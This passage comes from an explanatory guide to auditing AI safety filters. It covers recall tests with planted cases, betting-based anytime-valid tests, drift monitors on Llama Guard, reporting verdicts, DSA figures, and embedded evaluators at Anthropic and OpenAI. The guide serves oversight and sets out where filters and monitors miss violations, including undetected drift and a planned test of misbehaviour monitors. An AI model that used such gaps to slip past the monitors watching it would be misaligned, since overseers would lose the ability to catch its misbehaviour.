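| 20 | 6 | 20% | 0.03% | 1% |
| 60 | 8 | 93% | 1.0% | 26% |

If the alarm is set at four misses, the auditor has a 59% chance of catching the fall on any given day. If the fault lasts two days, the chance of at least one alarm is 83%. Tripling the number of cases reduces both kinds of error, but the auditor then needs 1,800 cases a month, and the operator's staff may begin to recognise them.

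Smaller falls in recall take much longer to notice. With 20 cases a day and an alarm at four misses in a day, the alarm takes an average of 1.7 days to go off if recall falls to 80% and 7.5 days if it falls to 90%. Twenty open requests also can't reveal a fault that affects only attached files or long conversations, so the auditor should rotate some harder types through the daily set and compare recall on each type with its normal level.

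This test could fail to detect a one-hour outage. If the 20 cases go out at random times, there is a 57% chance that at least one falls within the hour, but one or two extra misses usually won't trigger the alarm. The coverage measure is better for finding short gaps.

### Repeated tests

The last column of the table shows how testing every day raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate on fresh data every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. An operator could fairly object to an audit that reported only the one day the filter failed the test.

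The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by 30, which requires much stronger evidence each day. With 20 cases a day, the threshold becomes six misses, and the daily chance of detecting the fall drops to 20% (see table).

Pooling the data doesn't solve the problem if the auditor tests the running total every day. An auditor who keeps adding cases until an ordinary test gives a significant result will eventually get one, even if the filter meets its specification.

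### Testing by betting

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that stays valid however often the auditor looks at the results. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake and bets against the operator's claim. For example, the operator might claim that recall is at least 80%, while the auditor suspects it is 60%.

1. Start with a stake of 1.
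2. Send a planted case through the filter.
3. If the filter blocks the case, multiply the stake by 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If it misses the case, multiply the stake by 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. Each factor is the probability of that result if recall is 60%, divided by its probability if recall is 80%.
4. Reject the claim if the stake reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the permitted false alarm rate of 5%. Otherwise, send another case or stop without a conclusion.

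Here is an invented run of ten cases:

| Case | Result | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed | 2 |
| 2 | Blocked | 1.5 |
| 3 | Missed | 3 |
| 4 | Missed | 6 |
| 5 | Blocked | 4.5 |
| 6 | Missed | 9 |
| 7 | Blocked | 6.75 |
| 8 | Missed | 13.5 |
| 9 | Blocked | 10.1 |
| 10 | Missed | 20.25 |

The stake passes 20 at the tenth case, so the auditor rejects the claim.

If the filter's recall is exactly 80%, the bet is fair because the average factor is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1. If recall is higher, the stake shrinks on average. A stake that starts at 1 and can't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, because otherwise an auditor who always stopped there would make a profit on average. This is called Ville's inequality. The test is anytime-valid, meaning the 5% limit applies to the whole series of tests, however long it runs and whenever the auditor looks.

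The flexibility makes the test somewhat less sensitive. The auditor in the example needed six misses in ten cases, but an ordinary test fixed at ten cases would have required only five.

To confirm a claim, the auditor instead bets against recall being 80% or less. How fast the bet grows then depends heavily on the recall figure the auditor chooses to bet on. If true recall is 85.5%, a bet on that figure takes about 290 cases on average to reach 20, but a bet on 90% hardly grows (calculated here). Zhou and colleagues use a version that adjusts the bet to earlier results, so the auditor doesn't have to guess well.

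Another problem is that the stake shrinks while the filter is working. Suppose the auditor plants 20 cases a day, normal recall is 95%, and the auditor bets that it has fallen to 80%. After ten normal days the stake will typically be below one hundred-millionth. If recall then falls to 80%, the stake will need about eight days to reach 20. Zhou and colleagues address this by spreading the stake over many possible starting dates. If 1/30 of the stake is reserved for each day of the month, the part that starts on the day of the fall has lost nothing and needs only two or three days to reach 20 (calculated here from average growth).

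The method also lets the auditor use earlier results to choose each case, for example by concentrating on subjects where the filter seems weak. A rejection then shows that the filter falls short on some part of its traffic, but doesn't establish anything about its average recall. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, a system extracted facts about patients' circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and the automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In a simulation with science questions, an auditor who already knew the weak subject needed only about 15 to 25 cases.

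Passing such an audit shows little if the auditor searched badly. In the simulations, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a real weakness. Zhou and colleagues also prove that an anytime-valid test can't usefully certify a pass until the auditor has used a preset number of cases. They didn't test a safety filter. The biggest practical danger with planted cases is probably that those from the same template tend to fail together, so after one miss the bet is no longer fair and the 5% limit no longer holds.

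*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses betting to check whether a model still behaves like an earlier version. The paper's example is a regulator that certified a model and can now reach it only through an API. The regulator sends the same prompts to both versions, scores the replies, and bets that the scores differ by more than an agreed tolerance. In tests on models whose safety training the researchers had removed, a few hundred prompts were often enough to detect the change, and false alarms stayed below 5%. An auditor could compare two versions of a filter this way if the operator keeps the old one running. The result would show whether the filter had changed, but a changed filter may still meet its specification.

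Monitoring that continues for years may need a different standard, because limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5% makes any test slow to detect a real change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) instead fixes the average number of observations between false alarms and measures how long the monitor takes to detect a real change. By this standard, the auditor who plants 20 cases a day and raises an alarm at four misses would average one false alarm about every 63 days.

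### Alarms without labels

Planted cases and labels are expensive, so operators also track statistics that software can calculate from all traffic. Leong tested a monitor that compares the filter's latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier reference set and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ too much. It detected about 87% of the simulated changes, but most of those changes replaced harmless traffic with harmful prompts, which shifts the scores whether or not the filter makes more errors. The monitor also raised 5.4 times as many false alarms on varied production traffic until Leong recalibrated it.

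Sandoval and Topcu combine the alarm with a repair. A small probe reads the safety classifier's internal state and estimates the probability that each verdict is wrong under the operator's policy. The system reverses verdicts that are probably wrong and raises an alarm if likely errors become more common. They tested both on Llama Guard 3, with a language model supplying the correct labels.

To simulate drift, the researchers held back ten categories of harm from the probe's training and added them to the traffic one at a time, raising each category's share steadily from zero towards 30%. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. It also raised alarms in 14 of 90 runs without drift. A simpler monitor of the score distribution detected all 100 changes slightly later, at a median share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in the same 90 runs.

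These changes were very large compared with the worked example, where violating exchanges make up 0.01% of traffic. If a new kind of misuse raised that share tenfold, to 0.1%, it would still be less than a hundredth of the share at which the alarm typically went off.

When an alarm starts an audit, the system retrains the probe on 300 newly labelled items and tests it on another 300. It accepts the repair if recall and wrongful blocks are each no more than 5 points worse than before the drift. If the repair fails, the system can add 300 training labels at a time, up to 1,200, before someone has to fine-tune the classifier itself. Of 100 simulated episodes, 79 ended in an accepted repair, 64 of them at the first attempt. Episodes used a median of 600 labels and a maximum of 1,500.

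A test on 300 labels measures recall imprecisely, because only some of the items are violations. In one episode the researchers examined closely, the test set had 47 violations, so each miss lowered recall by about 2 percentage points. The classifier and its probe failed on that set because their recall was 74.5%, below the minimum of about 76%. On a larger set with 573 violations, they passed with a recall of 78.4%. The researchers acknowledge that the recorded failure came from the small test set and that the episode doesn't show that fine-tuning was necessary.

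The study also tested several drifts in a row. After each repair, the system recalibrated its monitor to treat the new traffic as normal. In two of the five sequences, the last category introduced never triggered an alarm. By then, the harmful categories introduced earlier made up 43% of the traffic the monitor treated as normal in one sequence and 54% in the other. With no alarm, there was no audit to produce new labels, so nobody could tell whether the undetected change was harmless.

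An auditor should therefore keep labelling on a schedule, even when no alarm has gone off. In the worked example, most of this effort should go into planted cases and blocked exchanges, because violations are so rare in passed traffic. Some of the planted cases should be new each month and based on misuse investigators have recently found, because last month's cases don't test how the filter handles a new kind of attack.

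The standard for comparison should stay fixed as well. In Sandoval and Topcu's sequences, the measured performance after each repair became the baseline for the next one. With a tolerance of 5 points per repair, recall could fall by up to 20 points over four repairs without any of them failing its test. An auditor can prevent this by comparing every result with the 80% in the specification as well as with the previous month's result.

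## Reporting the result and judging another party's audit

The auditor now has to turn the numbers from the worked example into findings that an outsider can check. Each finding needs to include the claim from the specification, the traffic and period covered, the filter version, how the auditor chose the cases, where the labels came from, the estimate with its interval, and a verdict.

### The findings in the worked example

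| | Wrongful blocks | Recall on planted cases | Recall on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | At most 0.045% of legitimate exchanges blocked | At least 80% of violating exchanges blocked | At least 80% of violating exchanges blocked |
| Population | One month's legitimate exchanges, app and API | Violating requests of three types, written by experts | One month's violating exchanges, app and API |
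| Filter | One version and one set of thresholds all month, checked in the logs | Same | Same |
| Sample | 400 of the 5,000 blocked exchanges, drawn at random | 300 cases, sent through the live filter over the month | 12,000 passed exchanges, drawn at three rates by risk score |
| Labels | Two reviewers, with an expert to settle disagreements | Set by the experts in advance | Two reviewers, with an expert to check every apparent miss |
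| Count | 332 legitimate | 256 blocked | 16 misses, all just below the blocking threshold |
| Estimate | 0.0415% | 85.3% | About 91% |
| 95% interval | 0.040% to 0.043% | 80.9% to 88.9% | About 19% to 95% |
| Verdict | Met | Met, for cases like these | Not shown |

The operator promised a level of recall on its customers' exchanges, so the last column gives the verdict on that promise. The planted cases are evidence in the operator's favour, but for a narrower claim. A fair summary would be that the filter blocked 85% of 300 violating requests written for the audit, and that the audit could not establish its recall on live traffic. If the operator's press release quoted only the 85%, the number would be correct, but readers would assume it described customers' traffic.

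The verdict on the planted cases is also fragile, because even a slight correlation between cases by the same author would bring the lower end of the interval just under 80%. The auditor should therefore state in the finding how many people wrote the cases and whether the interval accounts for that correlation.

### Why "not shown" has to be an allowed verdict

Under the specification's rule, the recall claim is met if the whole interval is at or above 80%, not met if the whole interval is below 80%, and otherwise not shown. A claim is also not shown if the cases don't represent the traffic the claim covers, however narrow the interval is.

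If the auditor could report only pass or fail, a small test would favor one side. Suppose a filter passes unless the whole interval is below 80%, and its true recall is only 70%. It would pass about 77% of tests with 20 planted cases, but only about 2% of tests with 300 (calculated here with the Wilson interval). An operator with a poor filter would therefore want the smallest test possible. If instead the filter failed unless the whole interval was above 80%, a hostile auditor could fail almost any filter by running a very small test. With three verdicts, a small test of the 70% filter usually ends in "not shown", which is accurate.

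METR (2026) made this kind of judgment when it reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. It did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Among other problems, it found that a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. METR could criticize the evidence without showing that the risk was high.

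An auditor who reports "not shown" should give the reason and describe the work needed to settle the question. For live recall in the worked example, the reason is that the first stage never escalated 9.45 million exchanges, and settling the question with a plain random sample would take about 3 million labels. The contract should specify what happens next, such as more testing, a temporary restriction or nothing. The auditor should base the verdict on the measurement, not on those consequences.

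### Fixing the analysis in advance

In the examples above, the same 300 planted cases gave a recall of 85.3%, which rose to 95% without the requests that the model refused and fell to 78.7% with late blocks counted as misses. Each choice is defensible, so anyone who chooses after seeing the results can pick the verdict.

The limits also need to be set before anyone knows the result. Once people know that the wrongful-block rate is about 0.0415%, the operator can propose a limit of 0.045% so that the filter passes, or a critic can propose 0.035% so that it fails.

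The parties should therefore agree on a written plan before anyone draws a sample. Besides the limits, it should settle:

- which version of the policy applies, and what counts as a block;
- how to count exchanges that the policy leaves undetermined, and exchanges whose text is missing;
- how many cases to test, and when to stop;
- which method to use for the interval, and whether it is one-sided or two-sided;
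- how to combine the verdicts of several graders;
- which groups of users or types of violation will get their own results.

Someone outside both organisations should hold a dated copy of the audit plan. The plan doesn't have to be perfect, because auditors will run into problems nobody foresaw. If they depart from it, they can publish the planned result first, then the revised one with the reason for the change. Readers can then judge whether the change was reasonable and whether it altered the verdict.

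### Questions to ask about a published figure

Most readers will see a claim such as "our filter blocks 99% of harmful requests" but never an audit plan. They can use each question in the table to find a common fault in such a claim. The calculations use figures from the worked example or from simple hypothetical tests.

| Question | What the answer may reveal |
|---|---|
| 99% of what? | The figure may be accuracy. A filter that never blocked anything would be right on 99.99% of the example's exchanges. |
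| How many cases, and how many failures? | The test may be small. Catching 99 of 100 violations is consistent with a true recall of 94.6%. |
| How did anyone find the violations that got through? | Perhaps nobody looked. Reviewers who read only blocked traffic will always calculate a recall of 100%. |
| Who wrote the cases, and when did the developers first see them? | The developers may have trained the filter on the test. |
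| Who decided which requests were harmful? | The grader may be a model that overlooks the same violations as the filter. |
| How many legitimate requests did the filter block at the same threshold? | A filter that blocks everything catches 100% of violations. |
| Does the figure count exchanges, conversations or attackers? | A filter that independently catches 80% of violating exchanges will catch at least one in 99% of conversations that contain three. |
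| Did the filter stop the request, or did the model refuse it? | The test may have measured the model's training with the filter switched off. |
| Which version ran, on which platforms, and on what date? | The operator may have changed the filter since, or may run it on only part of its traffic. |
| What other results did the test produce? | The 99% may be the best of ten categories. |

If there is time for only one question, the third is probably the best. An operator can usually answer the others from its own records, but finding the violations that got through takes separate work, and a vague answer suggests that nobody did it.

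Which version was tested matters even when the tester is competent and independent. AISI could not verify the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, so Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the repairs worked.

### Who controls the sample, the labels and the logs

An operator can change the result of an audit without altering a single number if it chooses which exchanges the auditor sees. The following procedure removes most of that control:

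1. The operator gives the auditor a list of every exchange in the month, taken from the service's own request log. The list contains ID numbers, scores and verdicts, but no text.
2. The auditor draws the sample with a random seed chosen after receiving the list.
3. The operator hands over the text of exactly those exchanges.
4. The auditor reports how many texts are missing and repeats the calculation with all of them counted against the operator.

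Suppose the operator can't produce 20 of the 400 blocked exchanges, and reviewers find 315 of the other 380 legitimate. If the auditor counts all 20 as wrongful blocks too, the upper end of the wrongful-block rate is about 0.0436% (calculated here), so the filter still meets its limit. If this worst case had changed the verdict, the auditor would have to report the finding as "not shown".

The auditor should also choose the reviewers, because lenient reviewers can improve a filter's measured results as much as a selective sample can. Privacy makes this difficult, since customers' exchanges may contain medical details or trade secrets. A small team can read them on the operator's premises, on machines that don't allow copying, after software has removed names and addresses. The operator should keep a record of who opened each exchange.

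Some operators won't let outsiders read customers' text, so their own staff have to label the sample. The auditor can still test these reviewers using planted requests, which pass through the same filter and appear in the same logs as real ones. If the operator mixes the planted requests into the reviewers' queue, including legitimate ones that the filter blocked, the auditor can measure how often the reviewers mislabel them. This doesn't replace reading the real exchanges, because planted ones may be easier to judge, but it would catch reviewers who routinely excuse the filter's mistakes.

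Auditors also need to keep their test prompts secret, because a developer that sees the prompts can train on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes confidential testing in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. This could suit an offline test of a classifier, but it is harder to use for planted cases in a live service, where the operator's ordinary systems process and store whatever a customer types.

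A second auditor should be able to repeat as much of the work as possible. To recheck the blocked exchanges, they need the list of IDs, the random seed, the stored text, the labels, and the version of any model grader. They could then relabel 100 of the 400 and see whether they find a similar share of wrongful blocks. To repeat the test with planted cases, they need the old filter and its thresholds, so the operator should keep a working copy of each version until the period for challenging the audit has passed.

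Contracts also determine what the public learns. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the results. But the company also reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and the contract excerpts it published count an assessor's own work product as confidential. An operator has good reason to withhold the text of a working attack, but much less reason to withhold the number of cases, the number of failures or the verdict. Before starting, an auditor should secure the right to publish those three things.

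An operator that can withdraw from an audit without any announcement can hide a bad result. METR carried out a pilot assessment of several companies and, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, calls for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public. According to a reader's comment on the report, a footnote acknowledges that companies could withdraw at any time without anyone announcing it. If operators can do that, the published audits will look better than the full set. Announcing each audit when it begins would solve this.

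### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring performance measurements for automated moderation. It applies to platforms that host users' posts, so its figures don't describe chatbot filters. The European Commission states that platforms' transparency reports should include the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems. The largest platforms must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), they have also had to use a common template since July 2025, and the first reports in that format were due at the end of February 2026.

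Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined those first reports from eight platforms. Five of the platforms reported these overall figures:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
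| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its systems missed nearly half of the violating content, which is possible if violations are rare. YouTube's recall is close to zero, perhaps because the company defined recall in an unusual way.

A reader can check whether such figures fit together. Every wrong verdict is either a miss or a wrongful removal, and recall and precision determine how many of each there are for every violating item. So if all three figures come from the same set of items,

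share of items that violate = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision)

By this formula, applied here to the published values, about 1.1% of the items behind YouTube's figures were violating. A system that never removed anything would have had the same accuracy, 98.9%. For TikTok the share is about 96%, so its figures must describe a set made up almost entirely of violations, and its precision can't be compared with YouTube's. For Snapchat the formula gives about 145%, which is impossible, so its three figures must come from different sets, from averages over countries, or from unusual definitions.

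The platforms also handled the language breakdown badly. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, X covered seven languages, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with a public database in which platforms must record each moderation decision. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on users' content on its own initiative under its terms of service, while the database contained about 170,000 such actions. The Act requires performance figures, but the first reports show that a template must also specify which items the platform has to test and who labels them.

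Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, by contrast, allows the regulator, Ofcom, to require a service to use accredited technology to detect terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. To be accredited, the technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy. But an accredited tool could still do poorly on one service's traffic or at a different threshold, so accreditation wouldn't replace an audit of the deployed filter.

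Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside audits of AI developers. Its SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2028, they must also hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance" (statute quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2026). According to MS Law Group, the auditor must assess whether the developer follows its framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. The technology distributor Carahsoft adds that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and a redacted report are due within 30 days.

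Cooley (2026), another law firm, reads the Act as a move from describing risk management to demonstrating that it works as intended. That is still mainly a review of process. The auditor would have to measure a filter's performance only if the developer's framework committed to a specific level, such as "at least 80% recall". A developer that promised "appropriate safeguards" would mostly have to show that it had some and followed its procedures. The Act may therefore discourage developers from committing to numbers. It also concerns catastrophic risks, so the audit probably wouldn't cover a filter for self-harm or harassment.

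California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how third parties can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. According to a digest of AB 1405 that CalMatters published before the bill became law, the state can investigate auditors, remove them from the registry and refer them to the Attorney General. The registry could help an operator or customer choose an auditor and complain about a bad one. But AB 1405 regulates auditors, and a registered auditor could still review only paperwork without measuring a filter's recall.

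### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

The companies have also made voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring independent evaluators inside. Later that month, they and other companies signed a White House accord, pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on their safety practices, NPR reported. None of these commitments set a level of filter performance.

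Anthropic has moved faster, and METR's staff started work there in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier have a narrow scope and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may dispute them in public. METR is in the third tier, which adds employee-like access.

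SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Accenture's work is the most relevant to filters because it includes testing safeguards, but Anthropic hasn't said which error rates Accenture will measure or on what traffic. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. That is normal in financial auditing, but readers should know about the payment, especially since the two companies already do business together.

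OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised evaluators employee-like access. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, who will have six weeks with a handful of models and selected evaluations and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

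According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objected that none of OpenAI's four assessors can see its internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

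Transluce obtained several terms that an auditor of a filter should copy. It takes no payment from OpenAI, controls the text of its report, and will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can state publicly whether redactions affected its conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise calls the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work an essential part of the agreement. Such rights let readers see which claims an assessor tested and confirmed, and which it never had the means to test.

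An auditor's access also includes time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which the researchers said had significantly worse judgement than people. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI, but the researchers reported this limitation themselves.

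None of the four assessments will measure how well OpenAI's filters work for its customers. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's statement that the first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. He also points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The closest to a filter audit is a proposed second assessment by METR of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models for misbehaviour, but the two organisations had not yet agreed on its scope. If METR plants known misbehaviour and publishes how much of it the monitors catch, that would measure the monitors' recall, but not the recall of the filters that check customers' requests.
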